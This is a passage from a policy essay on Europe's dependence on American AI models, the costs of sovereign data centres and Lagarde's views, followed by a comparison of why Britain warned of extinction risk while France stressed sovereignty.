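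Caudron, in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, takes the same objection further. American companies remain subject to American law wherever their data centres are, so he thinks nobody can guarantee European access. Daan Juijn, one of the people behind the scenario, had told Schaefer that few European firms can build data centres on the necessary scale, and that in the worst case Europe could cut the power to American ones on its soil. Europe could use this as a threat, but carrying it out would shut down the computers Europe had wanted.

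Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist, leads EuroStack, a campaign for digital infrastructure under European control. She wants governments and companies to buy more from European suppliers so that those suppliers have enough customers to grow. American-owned data centres would do little for this plan, even if they were in Europe and followed European rules.

Caudron wants Europe to stop chasing the most powerful models and concentrate on using practical ones. He compares a frontier model to a Ferrari in Paris, where buses and cargo bikes serve the city better, and recommends open-weight models for everyday tasks. His argument is persuasive for translation or office work but weaker for cybersecurity, because a defender with last year's model may face an attacker with this year's. Lagarde thinks a small lead in AI can also bring very large gains in medicines, finance and defence. But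 she agrees with Caudron that "good enough" models could handle most tasks, provided they run in European data centres.

Closing Europe's gap in data centres could cost up to €600 billion over ten years, according to Teleborsa's *AI, Lagarde* (2026). At €60 billion a year, that is about 4 per cent of the €1.4 trillion that European households save annually. Lagarde said the problem was a lack of markets to direct those savings into European projects. She also said that Mistral had just raised more share capital than any European technology company before it. Fear of dependence helps Mistral's business, and fear of powerful models may help companies that sell the safest ones, so listeners have similar reasons to treat both fears with caution.

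Europe also has some power over the United States. ASML is the only supplier of the machines that make the most advanced chips, and making each region self-sufficient in chips would cost more than $1 trillion upfront, according to an estimate in The Brussels Times' *ECB chief warns shifting economy defies forecasts amid AI and trade turmoil*. An American government that cut off European customers could therefore expect retaliation. But the retaliation would take effect more slowly than the cutoff, because a supplier can switch off a model within hours, while it takes years for new ASML machines to lead to working computers.

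People who mainly fear extinction want fewer companies to build ever more powerful models, while those who mainly fear dependence usually want at least one more, in Europe. Dependence also makes American warnings sound more self-interested. *Lagarde in Wien* (Ecker, 2026) reports that in Vienna, Lagarde doubted the motives of Amodei, Altman and Musk in calling for a slowdown.

So far, Lagarde has continued to talk about safety as well as sovereignty. *ECB's Lagarde says AI could trigger financial crises* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June she asked for AI governance modelled on nuclear non-proliferation treaties. In October, according to Boursorama's *IA : Lagarde appelle l'Europe à développer ses propres capacités technologiques*, she said that even rival powers have a common interest in keeping the most advanced models out of the wrong hands. She wanted the people who protect critical infrastructure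 to keep their access to these models.

### Britain and France as tests

Britain's record fits the location explanation fairly well. DeepMind was in London when Rishi Sunak decided to take the risk of extinction seriously, and he could hear the warning from Demis Hassabis in person. The British institute could also recruit former staff of frontier laboratories, which helped it become competent quickly.

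French officials heard mostly reassurance from their own AI industry, even though it included people who built advanced models. Paris has had a major AI laboratory since Meta opened one there in 2015, and Mistral's three founders came from Meta and Google DeepMind. The French case is evidence against the idea that building advanced models is enough to make people fear them.

Britain and France had different kinds of AI researchers. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines, and Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in the company. Yann LeCun, the leading figure at Meta's laboratory, rejected fears about such machines. A laboratory's location seems to matter mainly because it affects which experts a government meets, and those experts had formed their views before politicians took an interest.

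Funding suggests the same conclusion, but its effect is harder to separate from that of location. Open Philanthropy supported researchers in Oxford and London, and none of the large grants in the table went to France. France does have campaigners on extreme risks, including the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris, which helped to organise an international appeal in 2025 for "red lines" on AI, but they have not made loss of control a priority of French policy. Sunak chose Ian Hogarth to lead his taskforce two months after Hogarth had warned in the *Financial Times* about a race to "God-like AI", so Sunak had probably begun to share Hogarth's views before appointing him.

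The American case is a stronger reason to doubt that philanthropy decides how governments describe AI. The United States received most of the money in the table, yet its government removed much of its language about safety in 2025. Donors had paid to train people and produce research. Biden's officials used both, while Trump's officials at first mostly did not. Funding therefore explains which experts a government can call on better than it explains what its leaders choose to say.

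Dependence as an explanation fits France well, except that France is less dependent than other EU countries because it has Mistral, yet its leaders talk about sovereignty more than most. They did so long before the order of June 2026, so the order can only have strengthened an existing concern. A country with a promising developer has more to gain from a policy of buying European than one that would only replace American suppliers with French ones.

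Britain depends on American models at least as much as France does, but its ministers responded by trying to stay close to the laboratories, and they obtained early access to the Mythos models for their institute. Dependence made both governments reluctant to burden the industry, though it led the British to cultivate American companies and the French to support a rival. Dependence does little to explain why one government warned of extinction and the other did not.

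The two cases suggest that location, in the sense of contact with particular researchers, best explains British alarm, while dependence combined with hopes for Mistral better explains French policy. Two countries are too few to settle the matter, especially since Britain had both the laboratories and the grants, which makes their effects hard to separate. None of these explanations accounts for why both governments' AI policies have given discrimination a low priority, despite active rights groups in both countries.
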